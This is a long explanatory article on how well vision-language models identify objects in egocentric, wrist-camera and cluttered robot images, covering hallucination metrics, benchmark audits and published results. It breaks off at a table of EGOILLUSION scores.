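# How accurately vision-language models read egocentric, wrist-camera and cluttered robot images

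## What a robot's cameras see and what the model reports

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Roboticists use VLMs to describe what is in front of a robot, and the description often affects what the robot does next. VLMs learn largely from pictures people took and posted on the web, whereas a robot's images come from a camera on its head, chest or arm and are often blurred, partly blocked and full of objects. A scene reading is the model's description of which objects are in such an image and what they are like.

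A wrist camera sits near the robot's gripper and moves with the arm. One frame from above a crowded kitchen counter could show a finger of the gripper filling the lower left corner. The counter beyond it holds a chopping board with half an onion, a blue sponge, a mug seen from above, and a dark frying pan with a black vegetable peeler resting against the rim. The top edge of the image cuts through a white pill bottle. A model asked to list the objects in this frame might answer "chopping board, onion, knife, mug, sponge, salt shaker, frying pan."

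Five of the seven entries are right. The knife is an invented object, meaning the model listed it although it is not in the image (researchers usually call this object hallucination). The salt shaker is a misnamed object, because the model listed the white bottle under the wrong name. The peeler is a missed object, because it is in plain view but not on the list.

In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steer a real mobile robot using its camera images. One task was to switch on a lamp by pulling a small chain, but in one attempt the robot went for the lamp's stem instead. The chain and stem were the same silver colour, and the researchers suspect a perception problem. The model may have misnamed what it saw, though the researchers observed only the wrong movement and did not see the model give a wrong name.

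A proposer is the model or chain of models that suggests tasks for a robot from a description of the scene, as in Google DeepMind's AutoRT system. If the part that writes the tasks receives only the text of that description, it can tell the robot to put away a knife that isn't there or fail to suggest a task for a peeler that the description missed.

### From pixels to words

Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, has a typical design, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small "merger" network converts these into a form that a large language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

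Software must fit the image to the model before the encoder runs, and designs differ in how much detail they keep. Some models resize every picture to one internal size. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that in these models, a frame of 896 × 896 pixels produces exactly as much input for the language model as one of 224 × 224. Others cut the picture into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a model that uses up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus a copy of the whole image shrunk to the same size to preserve the overall layout. The encoder processes each tile separately, so a pan that crosses a tile boundary reaches it in pieces. Qwen's recent models keep the image near its original size, so the amount of input grows with the image's area.

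Commercial services do this fitting automatically, and developers may not notice it unless they look up the settings. OpenAI keeps an image's original dimensions by default for GPT-6 Astra, up to very large sizes, but its "low" detail setting shrinks the image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists a maximum long edge of 2,576 pixels for recent Claude models and 1,568 for older ones; the service shrinks larger images before the model processes them. Google's *Media resolution* page lists, for Gemini 3 and 4 models, a default of about 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a frame of video, so a robot frame sent as part of a video gets about a sixteenth of the tokens it would get as a still image.

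The robot's own software may have discarded detail before the model receives an image. The T-shirt-handling robot in *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) has four wrist cameras, and its software shrinks every stream to 224 × 224 pixels for the program that controls the arms. That program is not a VLM, but a developer who passes the same stream to one is already close to the 200 pixels below which Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes. No model setting can restore the lost detail.

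What happens next is easiest to follow in Qwen3.8, whose encoder the AllSpark Team (2026), in *ResVision*, took apart stage by stage:

1. The encoder divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. A stack of "attention" layers lets every patch draw on all the others, so that the numbers for a grey sliver can come to reflect the chopping board next to it.
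3. The merger joins each block of 2 × 2 patches into one visual token, which stands for 32 × 32 pixels and takes a place in the language model's input much as a piece of a word does.

Fine detail disappears between the patch stage and the finished visual tokens. The team fed the encoder pairs of fine stripe patterns with the light and dark stripes swapped. After the patch stage, the cosine distance between the two patterns was 1.42, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). In the finished visual tokens it was 0.07, so the language model received nearly identical inputs for the two patterns.

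A model may answer wrongly even when its encoder has preserved the relevant detail. In another test, the team placed rows of small, clear shapes in a strip ten tokens wide and asked how many there were. A simple classifier could recover the correct count from the visual tokens every time. The language model was nearly always right when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and always wrong when there were more. The figures from these artificial images do not carry over to a cutlery drawer seen from above, but the drawer poses the same problem of several objects sharing one token.

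### How a plausible object gets onto the list

The language model writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the visual tokens, the question and the words it has written so far:

P(next word | visual tokens, question, words so far)

All of these factors affect the result at once. When the answer already contains "chopping board, onion", "knife" is a likely continuation in almost any text about kitchens, and the visual tokens have to outweigh that likelihood to keep it out of the answer.

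The expectation comes from training. The Qwen Team gathered images and their texts from the web and had another model rewrite the captions to mention more of the objects, their layout and their surroundings. Boards, onions and knives appear together in such material because they appear together in kitchens. Researchers call this kind of learned expectation a prior. It is not a defect in itself, since seeing a white ring on a counter helps identify it as a mug. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, observed that many objects are so small or ambiguous in an image that only the context shows what they are.

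A little arithmetic shows when the prior takes over. A VLM does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the logic applies to anything that weighs evidence against expectation:

odds after looking = odds from the scene × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose that 80% of scenes with a chopping board and an onion also contain a knife, so the odds of a knife are 4 to 1. If the image clearly shows bare counter wherever a knife could lie, and that view is fifty times more likely without a knife than with one, the odds fall to 4 to 50, a probability of about 7%. If that area is instead a grey blur behind the gripper, which is equally likely with or without a knife, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A model that reports a knife is then making a reasonable guess, but its list of objects doesn't distinguish the guessed knife from the visible onion.

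*HII-DPO* (2026) removed objects from photographs and found that VLMs of various sizes and designs still said the objects were there, because the rest of the scene suggested them. *ReactBench* (2026) sorts similar errors by the association behind them. The missing object may be physically part of something visible (as a handle is part of a pan), have a role in what somebody is doing, or just be common in that kind of place. A language model assigned these labels, so they are a rough guide to the causes.

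*NoLan* (2026) gives a reason to think the encoder isn't to blame for all these errors. It took cases in which LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, had invented an object in a COCO photograph, and tested the model's image encoder separately. The encoder could usually tell that the object was absent. LLaVA-1.5 is long out of date, but the counting test on Qwen3.8 points to a similar gap between what the visual tokens contain and what the language model writes, which a sharper camera would not close.

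None of these experiments used robot frames. We infer from the arithmetic above that a model is more likely to report things that aren't there when a robot's view is blurred, shadowed or partly blocked, because these conditions weaken the visual evidence without changing the model's prior.

### Where the cameras sit

A fixed external camera stands beside the workspace or hangs above it. The external cameras in *ROVER* (2025) stood to the left and right of the robot, far enough away to show the whole arm. This kind of view is steady and shows the layout clearly, but objects look small and the arm is likely to pass in front of them. Camera positions are not standardized, so external views may differ considerably between laboratories.

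A camera on the head or chest produces an egocentric image, taken from the actor's point of view. Most of what researchers know about such images comes from people wearing cameras. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) lists the typical problems: the camera moves with the body, which causes fast motion and sudden changes of light; hands and held objects cover the most informative part of the scene; and the narrow field of view cuts objects off and lets them move in and out of the frame. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), which collected 3,670 hours of first-person video, found that a head camera pointing down gives a detailed view of the hands at work, while one at eye level pointing straight ahead misses what happens close to the body.

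A robot's camera view can also leave out objects that a task requires. In one task from Hu and colleagues, a toy lion and the drawer it belonged in were too far apart to appear in the robot's view together, so the model had to remember where each one was. A reading of any single frame would have left one of them out. Under the definition above, that is not a missed object, because a missed object has to be visible in the image. Error counts should separate these cases from missed objects, even though the distinction doesn't help the robot.

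The wrist camera shows the gripper and the object it is about to touch larger than any other camera does, but distant targets and the surroundings can fall outside its view as the arm moves, according to *FoveaVLA* (2026). *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (Duan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared camera set-ups on a two-armed robot at a table. With wide-angle lenses, the two wrist cameras together covered the objects, the grippers and the places where things had to go. With narrower lenses, they showed mainly the point of contact and could miss the rest of the table. Most of the fixed head camera's picture was background unless the researchers cropped it.

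Duan and colleagues studied programs that output movements, not descriptions, so their work is evidence about what each view contains and only indirect evidence about how well a VLM would describe it. The wide lens has a further drawback for a VLM. OpenAI states that its models struggle with fisheye images, the strongly curved pictures that very wide lenses produce, and that they may misinterpret rotated images. A wrist camera with a fisheye lens can produce images that are both curved and rotated.

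### What a photographer adds

A web-photo benchmark is a test built from photographs that people took and shared, usually drawn from COCO. A web search for "bike" brings up bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the picture. To avoid such views in COCO, Lin and colleagues took amateur photographs from Flickr and searched for pairs of things, such as a dog and a car, which turned up busier scenes. COCO images average 7.7 labelled objects, many of them partly hidden, so clutter alone does not distinguish a robot frame from a web photograph.

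A photographer chooses the subject, distance, angle and moment, judges whether there is enough light, and uploads the picture if it seems worth sharing. Grauman and colleagues contrast such photos with footage from wearable cameras, which record all the time and so capture unusual viewpoints and motion blur. The contrast holds at least as well for a robot. A person photographing a kitchen counter would step back until the pill bottle was fully in the picture. The robot's wrist camera takes its frame from wherever the arm happens to be, in the gripper's shadow and possibly in mid-swing.

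The places and objects differ as well. COCO's labels cover 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old could recognise. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from 176,000 recordings of real robots, made with wrist and side cameras. The most common settings were offices (about a third), laboratories (a quarter) and kitchens (a sixth). Some of these robots regularly work around objects that rarely appear in holiday photos, such as pipette racks.

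This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The shift hurts accuracy because the model has had less training on such views. It also means that a score on a web-photo benchmark no longer predicts how well the model will read the robot's images. Priors about which objects appear together shift too, since the items usually found next to a chopping board in web photos may not be the ones next to it in a particular care home.

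*ENACT* (2025) varied the camera's position and lens and found that models of that year did worse as the view moved away from what a human eye would see. A head camera at a person's height should therefore be a smaller departure than a wrist camera, though how unfamiliar either view is to a model depends on its training data. Chen and colleagues meant their robot frames for training as well as testing, and such views are less unfamiliar to a model trained on many of them.

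Five specific causes explain individual errors, which the general term "distribution shift" does not. Low resolution leaves an object with few visual tokens. Motion blur smears the edges that distinguish a peeler from a pen. An unusual angle hides an object's familiar profile, as when a mug looks like a ring. Occlusion occurs when another object, a hand or the gripper hides part or all of an object. Clutter means many objects close together, so that they overlap, touch or resemble one another. On the kitchen counter, several of these causes act at once, and the black peeler against the dark pan would be easy to overlook even in a sharp picture.

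## Measuring missed, misnamed and invented objects

The model's list for the kitchen counter had seven entries, and the frame shows seven objects apart from the gripper. To score the list, a tester compares it with what a person finds in the frame and counts four things:

- True positives (TP) are present objects that the model reports. The counter has five.
- False positives (FP) are absent objects that the model reports. There are two, the knife and the salt shaker.
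- False negatives (FN) are present objects that the model leaves out. There are two, the peeler and the pill bottle.
- True negatives (TN) are absent objects that the model rightly leaves out or denies.

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

| Measure | Question it answers | Kitchen counter |
|---|---|---|
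| Precision | When the model reports an object, how often is it there? | 5 of 7 |
| Recall | How many of the visible objects does the model report? | 5 of 7 |
| False-positive rate | When an object is absent, how often does the model report it anyway? | Unknown without a fixed list of absent objects |

Suggesting tasks for knives that aren't there lowers a proposer's precision, and never suggesting putting the peeler away lowers its recall. Many papers combine precision and recall in the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show which error a model makes.

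When a model calls a pill bottle a salt shaker, the mistake counts twice, as an invented salt shaker and a missed pill bottle. Neither precision nor recall separates misnaming from inventing or missing an object. Separating them requires matching each wrong name to the object at that spot. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that in free descriptions of web photographs, the vast majority of false positives were inventions and few were confusions between look-alikes. It used COCO's broad categories and models that are now old, so the balance could differ for a drawer of similar-looking tools.

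### Scoring free descriptions

CHAIR is a widely used score for free descriptions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced it in two versions:

CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per sentence = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

The first version equals 1 minus precision, so the kitchen list scores 2/7, or 29%. Later studies apply the second version to whole descriptions, so a single invented object counts against even a long text. *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both versions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of the objects the model mentioned, 14.6% were absent from the image, but 52.2% of its descriptions contained at least one absent object.

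CHAIR software searches the text for the names of COCO's categories and their synonyms, then checks any it finds against the image's labels and human captions. Kaul and colleagues point out that this matching mistakenly counts a "toilet seat" as a chair, and counts "customers" as people in the picture when a description says a fruit display is appealing to customers. COCO's published labels cover only 80 of the 91 kinds of object on its original list. They include cups and bottles but not sponges or peelers, so CHAIR would never register an invented peeler.

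A model can also get a low CHAIR score by mentioning very little. Kaul and colleagues note that a model could name one object correctly in one image, answer "A natural scene" for all the others and get a perfect score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall next to CHAIR for this reason. When Qian and colleagues applied a correction method called PAI to Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from 2023, CHAIR per object fell from 13.5% to 7.9%, but the descriptions became more than 60% shorter and F1 fell from 76.4 to 70.1.

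The wording of the request also affects how much a model invents. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), the original LLaVA had a CHAIR score of 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested newer models in conversations about 200 images. The larger Qwen2.5-VL models invented more than the smallest one, possibly because they described more. InternVL2.5 showed no such increase with model size.

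### POPE, step by step

Li and colleagues wanted a test that depended less on wording, and replaced the description with yes/no questions. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Take 500 COCO images, each with more than three labelled objects.
2. For each image, pick three labelled objects. The correct answer for these is yes.
3. Pick three COCO categories that the image's labels do not include. The correct answer for these is no.
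4. Ask the model about each of the six: "Is there a chair in the image?"
5. Compute accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of yes answers.

POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects (step 3). The random version chooses them at random. The popular version uses the most frequent categories in the whole collection. The co-occurrence version, which most papers call "adversarial", uses the categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

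The share of yes answers shows which models agree with almost everything. Several of the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 said yes more than 95% of the time. When half the correct answers are yes, a model that always says yes gets 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing, but an F1 of 67. An F1 in the high sixties is therefore little better than always answering yes.

The co-occurrence version matters most for a robot in a kitchen or a laboratory. The random version may pair a kitchen photograph with a question about a giraffe, which a model can answer correctly from the general look of the room. The co-occurrence version instead pairs it with a question about an absent refrigerator, an example from *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026). In that paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes for 2.9% of the absent objects in the random version, 7.5% in the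 popular version and 12.1% in the co-occurrence version, with the same images throughout.

When models describe an image freely, they also tend to invent objects that commonly appear alongside those in the image. Li and colleagues found that, in images containing a dining table, more than half of the objects the models invented were among the ten categories that most often accompany dining tables. In an example from Qian and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a kitchen counter with a blender on it and invented two bowls, one on each side. Their analysis of the model's internals suggests that the word "blender", which the model had already written, contributed to this error.

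When a robot works in one room, the absent objects a model might report are mostly things that belong in such a room but happen not to be there. POPE's co-occurrence counts come from COCO, which has no category for a pipette or a centrifuge. A good score on this version of POPE is therefore some evidence of how a model will do in kitchens, but very little evidence of how it will do in laboratories. To test for laboratories, a tester would have to compile a separate list of objects that usually appear together there.

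### What audits found wrong with POPE

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image the "laptop" was a mouse and keyboard, and in another the "broccoli" was parsley. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because the original labellers had overlooked an object, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

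If about 9% of the objects labeled "present" are absent, a model that answers every question correctly will seem to miss about one in eleven, while a model that tends to say yes will get credit for wrong answers. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 78B model had apparently missed 254 of 1,500 objects, a recall of 83%. After the corrections, about 78 misses remained and recall rose to 93%. Some later work, such as *Mask What Matters* (2026), uses the corrected labels, so a POPE score is hard to interpret unless its source states which labels it used.

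The October 2026 audit by Jayakumar and Thilak examines how software converts the model's output into a yes or a no. Some evaluation code compares the scores the model gives to particular vocabulary entries instead of reading a written answer. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and each of these with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak examined a rule that compares only the plain lower-case "yes" and "no". Across 9,000 questions, the model never produced either entry, because it always answered with a capitalised word preceded by a space. On the co-occurrence version, the rule turned 924 of the model's 1,644 no answers into yes. F1 was 76.1 under this rule, against 82.2 when the software compared the entries the model used.

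Jayakumar and Thilak then applied LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary numbers to Qwen2-VL, which has a different vocabulary. The F1 was exactly 0 even with their fuller set of entries, but about 85 with entries from Qwen2-VL's own vocabulary. Reading the answer as text avoids this fault, but it can also fail. For InstructBLIP, the text their program recovered did not begin with the model's answer, and the model scored 66.7, the same as if it had answered yes to every question.

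It is unclear how many published scores this affects. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that try to stop LLaVA-1.5 from inventing objects. None states how it read the model's answers, and five report improvements smaller than the 6.1 points that changing the reading rule alone can produce. The papers' scores for the unmodified model range from 73.5 to 82.1, but differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain that spread. Anyone who gets written answers from a commercial service doesn't face the vocabulary problem, but should still check a sample of the software's verdicts by hand.

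### Scores of recent models on web photographs

*To See or To Please* (2026) reports some of the newest published POPE results, for Qwen3-VL, which was released in 2025. These results use only 200 questions per version, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. Qian and colleagues tested the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, on the standard COCO version. The last three columns of the table follow from the published accuracies, F1 scores and shares of yes answers, given that the correct answer to half the questions is yes.

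| Model and source | Accuracy: random / popular / co-occurrence | Recall | False-positive rate, random | False-positive rate, co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*To See or To Please*) | 92.0 / 88.5 / 85.0 | 85% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (*To See or To Please*) | 91.5 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 83% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Qian and colleagues) | 87.6 / 86.6 / 85.5 | about 76% | about 1% | about 5% |
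| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (Qian and colleagues) | 87.7 / 86.6 / 85.6 | about 76% | about 1% | about 5% |

On the co-occurrence version, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have nearly the same accuracy but make different errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed about a quarter of the labelled objects and wrongly reported few absent ones. Qwen3-VL-8B missed fewer labelled objects but wrongly reported about three times as many absent ones. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so this may not be a real change between generations. Still, a robot developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether to expect missed tasks or impossible ones.

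Larger models did no better than smaller ones here. The recall figures are probably too low, because they appear to use the original labels, and correcting the labels raised recall for every model whose results Neuhaus and Hein report. As a baseline, recent open models recognise well over 80% of common objects in web photographs when asked about them by name. They hardly ever say an absurd object is present, but they say a plausible absent one is present roughly 5% to 20% of the time. Newer models, including Qwen3.8, may well do better.

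### Why a balanced test flatters precision

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. In a real scene, most of the things one could ask about are absent, and precision depends heavily on that proportion:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of questions about objects that are present.

Even with the same recall and false-positive rate, a model's precision falls when a smaller share of the objects it is asked about are present. Suppose a model has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On a balanced test with 100 present and 100 absent objects, it reports 95 of the present objects and 5 of the absent ones, so its precision is 95%. If the same model is asked about 80 categories in a scene that contains 8 of them, it reports on average 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 present categories and 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 absent ones.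 Its precision is then 7.6 / 11.2, or 68%, which means almost a third of what it reports is wrong.

Kaul and colleagues measured this effect by asking models about all 80 COCO categories in each of 5,000 images, compared with about six in each of 500 images in POPE. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, while its recall fell only from 90.8% to 85.7%. Precision fell from 58.0% to 7.7% for an earlier version of LLaVA, which answered "yes" about absent objects far more often.

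The example is simplified, because a model doesn't accept all absent objects equally often. Suppose a model closer to Qwen3-VL-8B has 85% recall, and that 10 of the 72 absent categories are plausible in the scene. If it wrongly answers yes 15% of the time for those 10 and 1% of the time for the other 62, it would report on average 6.8 real objects and about 2.1 absent ones, for a precision of 76%. Most of the false reports would come from the ten plausible categories. A developer who uses a long checklist of yes/no questions to identify the objects in a scene should expect similar precision, well below what POPE suggests.

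### Why different formats give different error rates

Yes/no questions, multiple choice and free description can give very different scores for the same model, even on the same images. Qian and colleagues turned POPE into multiple choice by asking which of four objects does, or does not, appear in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 72.8% in the random version and from 80.9% to 64.4% in the co-occurrence version. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell even more. In *ReactBench*, which includes images edited to contradict normal expectations, models correctly answered 59–67% of yes/no questions, 50–65% of multiple-choice questions and 19–28% of questions that required a short answer in their own words.

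Guessing accounts for part of this. Random guessing gets half of POPE right and a quarter of four-option questions, but free answers have no comparable floor. The options can also give the answer away. If a question about the kitchen counter offers "mug, canoe, giraffe, surfboard", a model can choose the mug without seeing it. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) lists such leaks and the order of the options among the distortions of multiple choice. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) similarly notes that a text-only model may succeed by picking the least wrong option without knowing the right one.

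The answer format can also change which kinds of error a model appears prone to. *V-FAT* (2026) tests whether models follow the image when text or expectation conflicts with it. With multiple choice, 32% of answers followed the misleading expectation, against 17% when the model answered freely. But free answers were more often wrong in ways that fitted neither the image nor the expectation, at 33%.

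Models may also process yes/no questions and free descriptions differently. Qian and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5 from using the visual tokens while it wrote its answer, but not while it processed the question. POPE accuracy fell by only one or two points, but the share of absent objects in free descriptions rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. When they instead blocked the visual tokens while the model processed the question, POPE accuracy fell to about chance. Qwen-VL-Chat behaved the same way. A yes/no question names the object, so a model can look for it while processing the question, whereas a description requires the model to consult the image as it writes. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones may work differently.

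A model that answers yes-or-no questions about objects accurately may not describe images accurately. Kaul and colleagues ranked eleven models by POPE, which uses such questions, and by the accuracy of their free descriptions. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.2. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, but when asked whether there was one, it wrongly said yes.

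Li and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that POPE answers agree well with descriptions. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent, only five appeared in its captions, and it said yes to 93% of the objects its captions mentioned. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues' check leaves out objects that a model would say are present if asked but never mentions, like the traffic light. A proposer that works from a checklist will often encounter this kind of error, but one that works from a free description may never do so.

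Subtracting scores from different tests doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses between web photographs and a robot's camera. Suppose a model scores 85% on POPE and 70% on a multiple-choice test with robot images. The change of format alone could account for the 15-point difference, since LLaVA-1.5-7B lost between 12 and 17 points on ordinary photographs when the questions became multiple choice. Subtracting a CHAIR score from a POPE score is even less meaningful, because CHAIR measures a share of the objects mentioned and POPE a share of the questions asked. To measure the loss due to robot images, a tester needs the same kinds of object in both sets of images, the same questions in the same format, the same proportion of absent objects and equally careful labels.

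## Published results on first-person and robot images

VLMs mostly get low scores on images from smart glasses, head cameras and robots. On most of the tests below, the best model answered roughly 40% to 60% of the questions correctly. Most of the questions concern distance, movement, counting or the state of a task, and researchers often discarded the easy questions before publishing a test, so these scores don't mean that models fail to recognise half of what a robot's camera shows.

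No researchers in these tests asked a model to list the objects in a robot's frame and then counted the ones it missed, misnamed or invented. The evidence on how accurately models read scenes is therefore indirect. It comes from the smaller number of questions about objects, and from a few comparisons in which little changed except the picture. The oldest results, from *EgoThink* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2023), are of historical interest only. GPT-4V scored 62 out of 100 on questions about whether an object was present, using first-person images from which the researchers had already removed the unclear ones.

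### Clear and faulty pictures from smart glasses

*WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that models make more errors on poor images. People wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses photographed and filmed scenes from daily life, such as meals, shops, plants and hobbies. Annotators wrote 2,520 questions about the images, each with a short correct answer. Fifty-four percent of the images have at least one of six faults that a robot's wrist camera can also produce: blur, darkness, rotation, or a main object that is cut off, partly hidden or too small.

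All ten VLMs tested scored 5.6 to 16.2 percentage points lower on the faulty images. The table gives the accuracy of four of them in percent.

| Images | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 58.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 42.6 |
| At least one fault | 45.5 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 26.4 |
| Low light | 58.5 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 32.1 |
| Cut off | 50.2 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 30.6 |
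| Blurred | 46.3 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 22.5 |
| Rotated | 43.1 | 43.4 | 39.4 | 24.7 |
| Partly hidden | 41.8 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 22.7 |
| Object too small | 30.9 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 18.7 |

The paper lists its figures for individual faults under the heading "errors", but these figures match the accuracies given elsewhere in the paper. The text also gives the smallest losses as 2.5 to 4 points, which contradicts the paper's scores.

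Chang and colleagues removed every question that all their main models answered correctly, which lowers the absolute scores and can also widen the gap between clear and faulty images. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly on clear images and 73 of 100 on faulty ones, and half the questions in each set are ones that every model gets right. Removing those questions leaves the model with 29 of 50 (58%) on clear images and 23 of 50 (46%) on faulty ones, so the gap grows from six percentage points to twelve. These scores are close to GPT-4o's actual result.

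The ratio of the error rates is more reliable, because the models made no errors on the removed questions. GPT-4o was wrong on 54.5% of the questions about faulty images and 41.5% of those about clear ones, a ratio of 1.3. The other three models in the table have ratios between 1.2 and 1.3. If the removed questions came mostly from clear images, as seems likely, the true ratios are higher.

The faults may not explain the whole gap in accuracy between clear and faulty images, because the two sets show different things and come with different questions. For example, images in which the object is too small might include many distant signs, with questions about their text. Low light barely affected GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chang and colleagues suggest that a lit object stands out when darkness hides its surroundings, but the questions about dark images may also have been easier.

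In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues gave four models the same high-resolution images and questions at two resolutions, 960 × 1280 and 1536 × 2048 pixels. On the images that weren't of documents, the higher resolution raised the scores of Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 2 to 5 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 2.5 points. The full set, including documents, had only 413 images, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

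GPT-4o graded the answers under instructions to fail refusals, wordy answers, and answers that referred to "the image" instead of the wearer's surroundings. An answer that a label is too blurred to read therefore gets the same mark as an invented product name. The difference matters for a robot because a proposer can respond to the first answer by having the robot move closer, while the second leads it to propose a false task. The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from each kind of answer.

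About one question in seven asks the model to identify something in the picture other than text. GPT-4o got 57.2% of these right, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 49.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.8%. GPT-4o did worse on counting (38.5%) and spatial relations (41.4%). Chang and colleagues report results by image fault and by question type, but not by both together, so readers can't tell how much worse models are at naming things in faulty images.

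### Two views of the same moment

A better comparison would show a model the same objects at the same instant from two cameras. *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It introduces E3VQA, a set of 4,000 four-option questions, each with a first-person and a third-person image taken at the same time. The images come from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos in which a head-mounted camera and stationary cameras film the same person cooking, repairing a bicycle or playing football.

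The paper's main results list "ego" and "exo" scores, which refer to the wording of the question, as in "What am I holding?" and "What is the person holding?" The models saw the images from both cameras every time. On questions about objects and their attributes, GPT-4o scored 72.5% with ego wording and 77.0% with exo wording, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.6% and 75.9%. The gap may show that models have trouble working out who "I" is, but it doesn't show which camera's images they read better.

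Another breakdown is more informative. Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by which image contains the answer and gave the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, again with both images in view:

- 64.8% when only the first-person image contains the answer
- 54.2% when only the third-person image does
- 66.3% when either image is enough
- 37.5% when the model needs both

The model did better when it had to rely on the head camera, probably because that camera was closer to the person's hands and what they held. This suggests that first-person views are not simply harder for the model, but the questions in each group differ, and they cover actions, counts and positions as well as objects.

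Lee and colleagues also gave models one image at a time. For questions that either image could answer, adding the second image raised accuracy only marginally. If that holds for each view separately, models did almost as well with either image alone as with both, and the choice of camera made little difference to those questions. This is the closest the published tests come to a controlled comparison, and it is encouraging for head cameras. However, it doesn't extend to wrist cameras, and it covers only questions that the first-person image can answer, which leaves out objects hidden by a hand or outside the frame. The third-person images are also video frames from stationary cameras rather than composed photographs like those on the web.

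When only one image contained the answer, adding the other lowered accuracy significantly, so sending a model the images from all of a robot's cameras may do harm. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model write three descriptions of the objects, attributes and relations it saw, one starting from each view and one from both together, and then reconcile them. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on object questions rose from 72.5% to 78.9% with first-person wording and from 77.0% to 82.8% with third-person wording. The method needs several model calls for each question.

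The absolute scores are low partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. GPT-4o generated 110,400 questions from single images. The researchers dropped those it could answer without any image and those for which seeing both images didn't change its answer. Human experts then selected and corrected 4,000 of the rest, with wrong options taken from the model's answers to other versions of the input. For most of the final questions, the two views suggest different answers. Many questions about a robot's ordinary scene are easier.

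### Invented objects in first-person video

WearVQA and E3VQA don't count invented objects. Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *EGOILLUSION*, set out to provoke them, using 1,400 first-person videos of cooking, painting, furniture assembly and similar activities. Annotators wrote 8,000 questions, many of them containing a trap. Ten models took the test, and the best overall score was 59.4%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 86.1% for people. Accuracy varied widely with the type of question:

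| What the question concerns | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects appear | 73.9% | 68.1% | 88.4% |
| What the person does with an object | 66.7% | 61.8% | 84.2% |
| Whether an object changes state | 58.4% | 56.5% | 91.1% |
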